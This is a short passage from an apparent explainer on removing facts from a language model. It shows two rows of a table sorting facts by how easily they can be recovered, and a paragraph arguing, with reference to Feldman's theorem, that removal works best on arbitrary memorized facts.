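| Arbitrary and easy to find | The year *The Shining* came out | A quick search | Small if the model or user can search |
| Derivable from general science | The boiling point of water on Mont Blanc | A calculation | Small unless the science goes too |

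Removal works best on facts in the first row, which are also the ones Feldman's theorem describes most directly. A model has to memorize these facts because nothing else in its training data predicts them, so after they are removed, it can't reconstruct them from what it still knows.
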